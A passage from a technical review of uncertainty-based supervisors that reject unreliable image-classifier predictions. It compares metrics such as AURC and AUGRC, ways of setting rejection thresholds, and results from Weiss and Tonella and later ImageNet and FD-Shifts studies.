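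They also object to AURC itself. If the first image the supervisor accepts is misclassified, $R_1$ is 100%, and that error inflates the average error rate for many steps afterwards. In a test set of 1,000 images, an error on the most confident image adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th most confident.

Traub and colleagues propose to divide the accepted errors by all images, as Chow did in 1957. They call the result the generalized risk, and its average over all acceptance rates is the AUGRC. In the 1,000-image example, the generalized risk is 90/1,000, or 9%, while the error rate among accepted images is 10.8%. The AUGRC has a simple relation to the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones:

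$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,p\,(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

It always improves when the accuracy $p$ or the AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues show that AURC lacks this property.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Two supervisors each rank ten predictions by confidence, and two of the ten are wrong. Supervisor A ranks one wrong prediction as the most confident and the other as the least confident. Supervisor B ranks them fifth and sixth.

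| Measure | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Error rate with 4 accepted | 25% | 0% |
| Error rate with 9 accepted | 11% | 22% |

With so few images, the step-by-step average for AUGRC is slightly above the formula's 0.10. B scores twice as well as A on AURC, but the two score equally on AUROC and AUGRC. An average over all thresholds cannot determine which to choose, because B is better for an engineer who can accept four images and A is better for one who needs nine.

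The weighting also affects results on real data. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. The score with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC because the other score had a few errors among its most confident predictions. Four such errors, out of 446, produced the peaks in the other score's curve. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may magnify mistakes in the test labels. Ranking 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

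Early errors still matter, because hardly any usable threshold will stop a confident mistake on a clearly visible sign. But AUGRC is the safer basis for ranking methods in general, and an engineer who knows the required acceptance rate should look at the curve at that rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies scientific reasoning, reports error rates at acceptance rates of 80% and 90% alongside the AURC.

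In their usual form, all these areas count every error equally, although reading an "80" speed limit as "30" is less dangerous than reading "30" as "80". *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends measures that can use other definitions of error, since plain accuracy is often misleading when some classes are rare. Some supervisors use two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to these supervisors by taking the best pair of thresholds at each acceptance rate. The resulting area is never worse than the ordinary one, and the paper describes it as an optimistic bound because it assumes that the best pair is always chosen.

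### Coverage breakpoints

Henriksson and colleagues ask how much a supervisor must reject to restore the classifier's original accuracy once outliers enter the test set. The coverage breakpoint is the highest acceptance rate that restores this accuracy. Their classifier was 91.9% accurate on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They added 10,000 images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, and counted every prediction on those as wrong, which cut accuracy to about 46%.

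A supervisor based on the maximum softmax score had an AUROC of 0.857 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet outliers, but it restored 91.9% accuracy only when it accepted no more than 22.6% of the images. A perfect supervisor could have accepted 50% at that accuracy, because 9,190 correct predictions make up 91.9% of 10,000 accepted images, half of the 20,000 tested. Henriksson and colleagues found no threshold that excluded every outlier while still accepting some images. The test was difficult because Tiny ImageNet includes some animals and vehicles that also appear in CIFAR-10.

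The goal at the breakpoint depends on each classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate classifier must meet a stricter goal. In the follow-up paper *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), the acceptance rate at the breakpoint fell as classifiers became more accurate. When all classifiers had the same 10% error target, the acceptance rate rose with accuracy, and the best classifiers accepted more than half of the mixed images. Breakpoints are therefore misleading for comparing classifiers, and a common error target is fairer.

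### Why AUROC alone is not enough

AUROC measures only how well the supervisor ranks inputs, without setting a threshold, so it gives neither an acceptance rate nor an error rate. It also doesn't measure how many errors the classifier makes, so a worse system can score higher.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) warns that uncertainty methods that change the classifier, for instance by adding dropout, can create new errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and its uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.80. A modified network makes 100 additional errors, all with higher uncertainty than any correct prediction, and ranks the old errors as before. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but its AUROC rises to 0.90. The AUGRC, for which lower is better, correctly reflects the decline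 by rising from 0.023 to 0.036.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as a joint measure of classifier and score. Several of them later argued with Traub for AUGRC. Both papers are based on the premise that a system should be judged by how many wrong predictions it fails to reject, a number it can reduce by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. Weiss and Tonella make a similar argument for their supervised measures.

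### Setting the threshold from false alarms

A supervisor in a car needs a single threshold. Weiss and Tonella choose it by limiting the false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions that the supervisor rejects. They collect the uncertainty scores of correctly classified validation images and set the threshold so that only a small share of the scores, such as 1%, 5% or 10%, reaches or exceeds it. With 820 correct predictions and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold is the 41st-highest score.

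The method does not use wrong predictions because, as Weiss and Tonella argue, the known ones may not represent those the system will meet. As a result, it does not limit the number of errors that get through, which depends on how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. It controls the false-alarm rate, or how often the supervisor interrupts the system needlessly, in familiar conditions, but that rate can be quite different in unfamiliar ones such as snow.

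### Setting the threshold from a limit on errors

To keep the error rate among accepted predictions within the user's limit, Geifman and El-Yaniv need labelled calibration images that were not used to train the classifier. They use the errors on these images to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, because a low error count can be due to chance.

Suppose a fixed threshold accepts $m$ calibration images, of which $k$ have wrong predictions. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value $b$ that solves

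$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the true rate is at most $b$ with 95% confidence.

With the 1,000-image example as the calibration set, the supervisor accepts 830 images with 90 errors. The observed error rate is 10.8% and the bound is 12.8%, so this threshold can't guarantee a 10% limit. A stricter threshold might accept 600 images with 40 errors, giving an observed rate of 6.7% and a bound of 8.6%, which is within the limit. The bound gets closer to the observed rate as the amount of data grows. With 9 errors in 83 accepted images, the observed rate would again be 10.8%, but the bound would be 18.2%.

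Trying several thresholds and keeping the one that looks best makes it more likely that the chosen threshold looks good only by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the bound for the stricter threshold rises from 8.6% to 9.7%, still just under 10%. When Gogulapati compared 315 rules at once, 15 errors in 846 accepted images (1.8%) gave a bound of 4.0%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to checking mathematical answers, requires that the list of candidates be final before anyone looks at the calibration labels. The paper also describes how to avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and calculating the bound on another.

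Geifman and El-Yaniv test few candidate thresholds because they use binary search. They sort the calibration images by confidence and test the middle threshold, then try a more lenient one if the bound meets the target or a stricter one if it doesn't. For about 5,000 images, the search takes 13 steps, and each step gets 1/13 of $\delta$. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 2% and 99.9% confidence, 84.7% of a separate set of test images passed the resulting threshold, and the classifier was wrong on 1.5% of those. The test error rate stayed below the bound in every experiment they reported, across three image datasets.

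A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate among accepted images. Supervisor A above has an error rate of 11% when it accepts nine images and 25% when it accepts four. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for cases like this. They are weaker than a Clopper-Pearson bound because they limit the average chance, over possible calibration sets, that an accepted prediction is wrong, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound holds for most individual calibration sets.

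### What the guarantee assumes

All of these calculations assume that future images resemble the calibration images, and the standard form requires every image to be an independent draw from the same source. Geifman and El-Yaniv met that condition by randomly splitting one collection into calibration and test halves. Images from a car's camera don't meet it. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate photographs, and changes in the weather can make later images differ from the calibration images.

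Suppose a supervisor's accepted predictions are wrong 1% of the time in clear weather and 15% of the time in snow. If 5% of the accepted calibration images show snow, the overall error rate is 1.7%, which would meet a 2% target given enough data. If half the accepted images in winter show snow, the rate rises to 8%. This can happen even though the original calculation was correct, because the guarantee covered only the average error over the calibration mix of conditions. It did not cover the error rate in snow alone or the error on any single image.

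*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents a method that limits the error rate separately for each of two classes. The guarantee still holds when one class becomes more common, for example when a car moves from motorways to a city with many more stop signs, as long as the signs look the same. It no longer applies if snow changes how the signs look.

### Thresholds for unforeseen conditions

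Engineers could add snowy or otherwise difficult images when they tune the threshold, but they don't know which difficulties the system will encounter. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding such images still helps. They used existing classifiers, with two network designs for each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers). They tested four supervisors on each network, two that used its outputs and two that used its internal features, for 24 combinations.

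Every combination faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were collections of outliers, three were changes to brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were adversarial attacks. The supervisor's task was always to reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, regardless of whether an image was familiar. For each threat, the team tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

| Images used to set the threshold | What the engineers know |
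|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Nothing about possible threats |
| Ordinary images and the target threat | The threat the system will meet |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | Some threats, but not the right one |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The right threat among many others |

They then tested each threshold on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the target threat.

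The team also needed a way to judge thresholds. They first used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, and the share of wrong predictions that the supervisor rejects. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting supervisor rejected every test image. When 90% of the tuning predictions are wrong, rejecting everything gives an F1 score of 0.95, so the team balanced the numbers of wrong and correct predictions before using F1. They also tried the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of wrong predictions rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. The g-mean is 0 for a supervisor that rejects everything. In the 1,000-image example, F1 is 0.51 and the g-mean is 0.67.

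Knowing the target threat gave the best thresholds. This is the least realistic of the four situations, because engineers who had images of that threat would normally use them to train the classifier. Adding images of all nine threats worked no better than adding images of only the other eight, apparently because the target threat's images were too small a share of the total.

Adding only the wrong threats improved thresholds tuned with balanced F1 and worsened those tuned with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. Using ordinary images alone with the g-mean gave better results measured by g-mean, and the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable by F1. They recommend using ordinary images alone when the threat is unknown. In one case they examined closely, the mixture of threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions,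 which moved the threshold away from its best position.

The tests compare ranks over 216 cases for each measure, so they show which approach tended to do better but not by how much. They still weaken published results that rely on AUROC or on thresholds tuned with the same kind of images used for testing, because those results depend on information that engineers will usually lack.

The study is also relevant to Weiss and Tonella's method. It tested a common rule that accepts 95% of correct predictions, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%. Compared with g-mean tuning, the rule rejected fewer correct predictions but accepted more wrong ones, and it scored worse on both F1 and the g-mean. But both measures weigh the two kinds of mistake in a fixed way, so the 95% rule could still be the better choice if an unnecessary stop on a motorway is more dangerous than a misread sign.

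## The Weiss and Tonella experiment on four image tasks

In 2021, Weiss and Tonella measured how much supervisors raise accuracy on four image-classification tasks. They reran the experiments for an extended version, adding Flipout networks and eleven guidelines for engineers. The extended version appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability* in 2023. The figures below come from it unless dated 2021.

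All the networks are small or old by today's standards. Two of the designs come from online tutorials, and the ImageNet networks belong to the EfficientNet family from 2019. The single CIFAR-10 network classified 82% of the test images correctly, ten percentage points less than the CIFAR-10 classifier that Henriksson and colleagues used in 2019. The experiment therefore shows what a supervisor can do for classifiers that still make many mistakes.

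### Four tasks and fifteen combinations

The four tasks differ widely in difficulty:

- **MNIST** consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Even simple networks do well on it.
- **CIFAR-10**, the collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is harder.
- **Traffic signs** come from several European collections. Many of the images are of poor quality, and some signs are far more common than others.
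- **ImageNet** has photographs in 1,000 classes. Here Weiss and Tonella used eight EfficientNet networks that others had already trained.

For the first three tasks, Weiss and Tonella trained their own networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They compared a single network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 50 networks, and a Flipout version of the design. They used three uncertainty scores for the single network (maximum softmax, margin and entropy) and four for each of the other types (variation ratio, mean softmax, predictive entropy and mutual information), which makes fifteen combinations of network type and score. For ImageNet they used pretrained networks, so they could test only the seven combinations that use a single network or dropout.

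Weiss and Tonella tested every combination on clean and corrupted test images. The corrupted digits came from MNIST-C, a published variant of MNIST, and they made the other corrupted images with standard image transformations. The corrupted images are shifted inputs. The experiment included no outliers, adversarial images or deliberately ambiguous images.

Weiss and Tonella set the thresholds on clean validation images, for target false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and kept them unchanged for the corrupted images.

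### Accuracy gained and images rejected

These are the results for the single network with the maximum softmax score. The ImageNet rows are averages over the eight networks.

| Test images | Unsupervised accuracy | Supervised accuracy, 1% target | Acceptance rate, 1% target | Supervised accuracy, 10% target | Acceptance rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
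| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| MNIST, clean | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Traffic signs, clean | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

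At the 10% target, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rises from 0.82 to 0.89, and the supervisor accepts 83% of them. The gains on corrupted MNIST (0.76 to 0.96) and corrupted ImageNet (0.50 to 0.75) are much larger, but the supervisor rejects about half of the images in those two sets.

At the 1% target, CIFAR-10 gains about one point. The gain could not exceed 1.7 points, because the supervisor rejects only 2% of the images.

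The trade-off between blocking wrong predictions and keeping correct ones is best for the traffic signs. At the 1% target, the supervisor blocks about half of the wrong predictions on clean images and only about 1% of the correct ones. To block half of the wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, it must also block 10% of the correct ones. The maximum softmax score evidently separates wrong predictions from correct ones far better for the signs than for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

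Weiss and Tonella write that a system without a supervisor will make "six times more faulty predictions" on corrupted MNIST. That is roughly the ratio between the error rates, 24% of all predictions against 4% of the accepted ones. The number of errors differs by more, a factor of about twelve. Of 1,000 corrupted digits, the network misclassifies 240, and only about 20 of those errors pass the supervisor, partly because it accepts only 490 predictions in total.

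### False alarms on corrupted images

The table also reveals how many correct predictions the supervisor rejects. If $p$ is the unsupervised accuracy, $s$ the supervised accuracy and $a$ the acceptance rate, then accepted correct predictions make up a share $s\,a$ of all images, and the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - \frac{s\,a}{p}$$

For corrupted MNIST at the 10% target, $s\,a$ is 0.96 × 0.49, or 0.47. The network classifies 76% of the images correctly, so the supervisor accepts 62% of the correct predictions and rejects the other 38%, a false-alarm rate almost four times the target.

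The same calculation gives the following shares for the other test sets, listed with the share of wrong predictions that the supervisor blocks. These shares are calculated from figures rounded to two decimals, so they may be off by a few percentage points.

| Test images, 10% target | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 10% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11% | 50% |
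| MNIST, clean | 9% | over 80% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 38% | 92% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 10% | 86% |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 13% | 90% |
| ImageNet, clean | 10% | 51% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 19% | 73% |

On clean images, the thresholds work as intended, with a false-alarm rate of 9% or 10% on all four tasks. On corrupted ImageNet, the rate doubles. With a 1% target, the rate rises to about 8% on corrupted MNIST and 4% on corrupted ImageNet. Corruption makes the network less confident even when its answer is right, so a threshold set on clean images rejects many correct answers.

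A 10% target therefore does not limit false alarms to 10% in bad conditions. The supervisor still screens corrupted images strictly for errors, and raising too many false alarms is safer than missing errors if the fallback can handle the extra work.

### How much shift the corrupted sets contain

Weiss and Tonella conclude that supervisors are particularly effective on corrupted data. Their evidence comes from two of the four tasks, MNIST and ImageNet, where corruption lowers the single network's accuracy by 21 and 24 points. Accuracy falls by one point on the traffic signs and not at all on CIFAR-10. The Flipout network for CIFAR-10 is slightly more accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones (0.71 against 0.69).

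Weiss and Tonella don't explain why the transformations had so little effect on these two tasks. The corrupted CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images are hardly more difficult than the clean ones, and the supervisor treats both alike, so these images can't show how it would perform under a serious change in conditions.

Even the clean traffic sign test images may differ from the images used to set the threshold. In a separate test of Flipout training, most networks of the design used in the main experiment classified 91% to 94% of the validation images correctly, but the Flipout network in the main experiment classified only 78% of the clean test images correctly. Differences between the two procedures could explain some of that gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the test images were harder. This would help explain why a 1% target already left so many errors to catch.

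### Which supervisor ranked best

Weiss and Tonella ranked the combinations by $S_1$-score, the harmonic mean of supervised accuracy and acceptance rate, and averaged the ranks over the three trained tasks, both test sets and all three targets. No combination was best in every case, but they judged ensembles the best overall. Flipout was clearly the worst.

The 2021 study had eleven combinations, and the extended study had fifteen. The rows below show the published ranks averaged within each type of network. A lower rank is better.

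| Type of network | Average rank in 2021 (of 11) | Average rank in the extended version (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Flipout | not tested | 12.6 |

Single networks ranked first in 2021, but ensembles rank first in the extended version. The only changes were a new round of training and the addition of four Flipout combinations, which mostly ranked at the bottom. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than the single network both times, even though it has a stronger theoretical justification and needs many runs per image.

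The case for ensembles also depends heavily on one score, variation ratio. In the extended version, ensembles with this score have an average rank of 2.8, by far the best. With the other three scores, their average rank is between 6.1 and 7.6, about the same as a single network with its maximum softmax score (6.2).

Part of that lead comes from a looser threshold for variation ratio. The ranking is meant to compare supervisors at equal false-alarm rates, but on clean MNIST at the 10% target, the ensemble rejects only about 4% of its correct predictions with variation ratio and 9% or 10% with the other scores. The 4% follows from its accepting 95% of the images and being right on 98% of those. The score is probably too coarse to reach the target. If all 50 networks agree on 96% of the correct predictions, those predictions all get the same score, so a threshold must reject either all of the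 correct predictions or at most 4% of them.

The difference is even wider on corrupted MNIST. Variation ratio accepts 65% of the images at 0.91 accuracy, and mean softmax accepts 46% at 0.96. Variation ratio gets the higher $S_1$-score because the score gives acceptance and accuracy equal weight. An engineer who cares more about avoiding errors might well prefer mean softmax.

Ensembles do provide a better classifier, at least on CIFAR-10. The next table uses the maximum softmax score for the single network and mean softmax for the other types, all at the 10% target. Each cell gives the unsupervised accuracy, the supervised accuracy and, in brackets, the acceptance rate.

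| Type of network | CIFAR-10, clean | MNIST, corrupted | Traffic signs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.82 to 0.89 (0.83) | 0.76 to 0.96 (0.49) | 0.79 to 0.96 (0.74) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.82 to 0.89 (0.83) | 0.75 to 0.96 (0.49) | 0.80 to 0.98 (0.69) |
| Ensemble | 0.86 to 0.94 (0.83) | 0.75 to 0.96 (0.46) | 0.81 to 0.99 (0.68) |
| Flipout | 0.70 to 0.77 (0.81) | 0.71 to 0.93 (0.51) | 0.77 to 0.97 (0.68) |

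On CIFAR-10, the supervised ensemble is five points more accurate than the supervised single network at the same acceptance rate. The ensemble is already four points more accurate before any supervisor rejects an image. On corrupted MNIST, an ensemble of 50 networks does no better than a single network.

*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a later paper from the same group, reports similar results from a wider set of studies. Ensembles often perform best, but no technique does so consistently. The group also found no statistical difference between variants of the softmax score in detecting misclassified images. For small devices such as a wildlife camera, the group recommends the maximum softmax score because it takes little computation.

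### Why Flipout came last

The Flipout network for CIFAR-10 classified only about 70% of clean images correctly. With a supervisor it reached 0.77, still below the ordinary network without one. A rise in supervised accuracy is a poor reason to choose an uncertainty method that makes the classifier itself less accurate.

Training was also unreliable. The first Flipout networks for traffic signs reached an accuracy of 6%, and Weiss and Tonella repeated the training until one run worked. To find the cause, they trained 100 more networks, ten in each of ten settings. With the original settings, two of the ten runs stayed at 6% and a third stopped at 70%. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, caused numerical errors in all twenty runs. With a little momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next, nine of the ten runs worked.

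Using fewer Flipout layers was the most reliable fix. The original design had six convolutional and two dense Flipout layers. With four convolutional and two dense, six of ten runs still failed. In the four settings with only two convolutional Flipout layers, only one dense Flipout layer, or both, all 40 runs succeeded, with accuracies of 96% to 98%.

Weiss and Tonella changed the layers and left the rest of the design alone, as some tutorials suggest, and they conclude that engineers shouldn't do this. A Flipout network designed and tuned as one might compete with the others. They advise starting by changing only the last layer.

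### Samples, training time and dropout rate

Weiss and Tonella measured supervised accuracy for every ensemble size from 2 to 50 and every number of dropout runs from 2 to 100. They found that about 20 networks or runs were enough for every score except variation ratio. Twenty networks is four times the five that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended. The published curves are for mean softmax on clean images at the 10% target.

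Weiss and Tonella also checked how much supervised accuracy changes when the number of training epochs or runs changes slightly. The better a supervised network performed, the less its accuracy changed. The relation was statistically significant in 457 of 462 cases, but that count overstates the evidence because neighbouring epochs of one training run produce nearly the same network.

To test the effect of the dropout rate, Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each of nine rates and averaged the results. They judged the uncertainty scores by average precision, which measures across all thresholds how many of the rejected predictions are wrong. The dropout rate made little difference up to 0.7 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the scores began to get worse at around 0.4. They suspect that the position of the dropout layers is the cause, since the CIFAR-10 network has none just before its output.

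### How many trained networks stand behind each figure

Although the experiment involved many networks, every single-network figure for MNIST, CIFAR-10 or traffic signs describes one trained network. The 153 networks in the 2021 study are an ensemble of 50 plus one single network for each of these three tasks. The extended study reports 246 networks and more than 3 billion predictions. For each task, the dropout figures also come from the single network, so seven of the fifteen combinations share it. Another four share one ensemble, and the last four share one Flipout network.

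The total of 246 is hard to reconcile with the described experiments, since ten networks for each combination of nine dropout rates and three tasks already make 270. The dropout networks were used only to study dropout and don't add to the evidence for the main results.

Each figure comes from one network, so the tables can't show how much a result would change if someone trained the same design again. Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea. In the 2021 paper, the single network's accuracy on corrupted MNIST rose from 0.74 to 0.96 at an acceptance rate of 0.48, almost the same as in the extended version. On clean traffic signs at the 1% target, it rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the 2021 paper and from 0.79 to 0.88 in the extended version. Ordinary retraining can thus shift a result by two or three points, which could account for most of the differences between supervisors but not for the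 large gains. On clean CIFAR-10 at the 1% target, for instance, all seven combinations that use the single network have an $S_1$-score of 0.90, and their ranking depends on decimals the table omits.

The ImageNet averages are taken over eight pretrained networks. Both papers use the same eight, so the second paper is not an independent check on the averages.

### Is a supervisor "always effective"?

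The first guideline in the extended version is "Use a supervisor, as it is always effective." In 2021, Weiss and Tonella had worded it as "Anything is better than nothing." They had also written that supervisors had "some capability" to raise accuracy. The extended version changed this to "good capability", although its main new evidence was the disappointing results of Flipout networks.

The guideline holds in the sense that no supervised accuracy in the table is lower than the unsupervised accuracy beside it. Some are only equal to it. On clean MNIST at the 1% target, for example, the single network stays at 0.97 with all three scores. The test is also easy to pass, because accuracy among accepted images rises whenever the rejected predictions are wrong more often than average.

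Supervision looks less favourable on other measures. Out of 1,000 corrupted digits, the single network delivers 760 correct readings without a supervisor and about 470 with one at the 10% target. The $S_1$-score, Weiss and Tonella's own measure, falls from 0.86 without a supervisor to 0.65 with one. At the 10% target, every combination in the table has a lower $S_1$-score than the same network would have if it accepted every image. $S_1$ is a poor guide to whether a system needs a supervisor, but the drop means that "effective" here refers only to accuracy on accepted images.

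Four tasks and one kind of difficult image are too little evidence for the word "always". Weiss and colleagues later tested 16 supervisors and found that those best at ambiguous images did worse on the other kinds. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* sums up that study with the remark that all supervisors show some weaknesses.

The choice of supervisor appears to matter on the corrupted ImageNet images, although Weiss and Tonella call it "not critical". At the 10% target, the single network with the margin score accepts 57% of these images and classifies 72% of those correctly. Dropout with mutual information requires more computation, yet it accepts 58% and classifies only 67% of those correctly.

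The experiment still supports a narrower version of the guideline. On clean and moderately corrupted images, the predictions left after rejecting these networks' least confident ones were more accurate overall than the full set. Whether that gain justifies the rejections depends on the fallback for rejected images, and the experiment didn't include one.

### Choosing and checking a supervisor in practice

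The remaining guidelines mostly follow from the rankings. Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles where there is enough computing power, and dropout or a single network where there isn't. They suggest variation ratio when many runs are feasible, but the uneven thresholds weaken that recommendation. Because no supervisor was best in every case, they also tell engineers to compare several on their own system.

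They ran all the experiments with uncertainty-wizard, their tool for such comparisons. It extends Keras, a popular programming interface for neural networks. Ordinary Keras fixes whether dropout is on or off when a trained network makes predictions. With uncertainty-wizard, an engineer can switch dropout on or off for each request, and so use the same network for ordinary predictions and for Monte Carlo dropout. The tool also converts existing Keras networks that have at least one dropout layer, and it can compute several scores from the same set of runs. For ensembles, it stores each network on disk and loads it into a separate process, so several small networks can train in parallel. *Uncertainty-Wizard* (2020), the paper that introduced the tool, reports speed tests on two machines.

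The software is free and open source. In *Uncertainty Wizard*, the download page for version 0.4.0, Weiss and Tonella report testing it on Python 3.8. The code was last changed in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. It will probably need some repairs to work with current software.

Weiss and Tonella acknowledge that they tested only four tasks, although they chose them to be diverse. They also note that other training settings might give different results, so they used existing designs where they could. Their corrupted images may not resemble the conditions a real system meets, and no experiment can simulate unexpected conditions in advance. Their last guideline is therefore to keep monitoring the supervisor after deployment and to adapt it.

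The acceptance rate is the easier to monitor of the two figures they propose for this, because it requires no correct labels. A drop like the one between clean and corrupted MNIST, from 88% to 49%, would be obvious within a few hundred images. Someone has to label a sample of the accepted images to notice a drop in supervised accuracy.

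## How the gain depends on the classifier and the score

Weiss and Tonella tested small or old networks, which made many errors for a supervisor to catch. Other researchers have since tested far more accurate classifiers, and some have looked for a score that works better than the maximum softmax score.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

The widest comparison of classifiers, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 523 pretrained networks on ImageNet, with the maximum softmax score as the confidence. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, gave the best results. One of them reached 95% accuracy while accepting 80% of the images, and 99% while accepting 47%. No other type of network reached 99% accuracy while accepting more than 30% of the images.

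A supervisor can therefore help a strong classifier too, but the classifier's accuracy without one doesn't predict by how much. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, was more accurate over all images than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM and had a better AURC. Yet no threshold raised its accuracy on accepted images above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% whenever the supervisor accepted fewer than half the images. Of the two, an engineer who needs more than 95% accuracy and has a good fallback for rejected images would have to choose ViT-B/32-SAM.

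A network's size doesn't reliably predict how well it ranks its errors either. In some families, larger networks ranked their errors better, and in others they ranked them worse. Plex L, a modified transformer trained on 4 billion images partly to get good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen other vision transformers did better, including small ones with 22 and 36 million weights, and the best reached 0.885. Vision transformers from some other training recipes did worse, and Galil and colleagues could not identify what the good recipes had in common.

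Of the training methods compared, distillation helped most. It trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, called the teacher. When two networks differed only in whether they were distilled, the distilled one almost always had the higher AUROC, even if its teacher ranked errors poorly. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs consistently lowered the AUROC. All these tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show how the same networks would perform in snow.

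### Elaborate scores on shifted images

FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built for their critique of evaluation practices, does include changed conditions, with test images that are ordinary, shifted or outliers. Four research communities had developed confidence scores to catch a classifier's errors but had rarely compared their scores with each other's. FD-Shifts applies the same tests to scores from all four, using six image collections that include photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and tissue samples from several hospitals (CAMELYON-17). Jaeger's team evaluated the scores by AURC and averaged most results over five training runs.

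The table gives the AURC as a percentage, and lower is better. The classifiers are small convolutional networks.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | iWildCam, ordinary | iWildCam, shifted | CAMELYON-17, ordinary | CAMELYON-17, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.0 | 28.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| Mean softmax, Monte Carlo dropout | 6.7 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
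| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 29.0 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| Learned confidence output | 9.1 | 32.7 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |

ConfidNet adds a part to the classifier that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence output is part of the classifier from the start of training.

ConfidNet beat the maximum softmax score on tissue samples but did worse on wildlife photographs, where its AURC was more than twice as high. Monte Carlo dropout was slightly better than the maximum softmax score in five of the six columns, at least on CIFAR-100 partly because dropout made the classifier itself more accurate. Monte Carlo dropout was much less reliable with a vision transformer. On the shifted tissue samples, its AURC was 30.4%, compared with 6.3% for the maximum softmax score.

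Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat a softmax baseline across a realistic range of conditions. They count the dropout average as a softmax baseline, so the conclusion concerns learned scores and distance scores. Methods designed for outliers did best on outliers that look nothing like the training images, but not on shifted images.

The benchmark also revealed a numerical problem that makes the maximum softmax score look worse than it is. Software usually stores softmax outputs as 32-bit numbers, which can't distinguish 0.99999999 from 1. A very confident classifier produces many outputs this close to 1, and the supervisor can't rank them once they round to 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the predictions and lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. With 16-bit numbers, the AUROC fell to 0.693. Computing the softmax layer with 64-bit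 numbers nearly eliminates the problem. When a new score beats a 32-bit softmax score on a confident classifier, rounding may account for part of the difference.

### Five reasons for falling short of a perfect ranking

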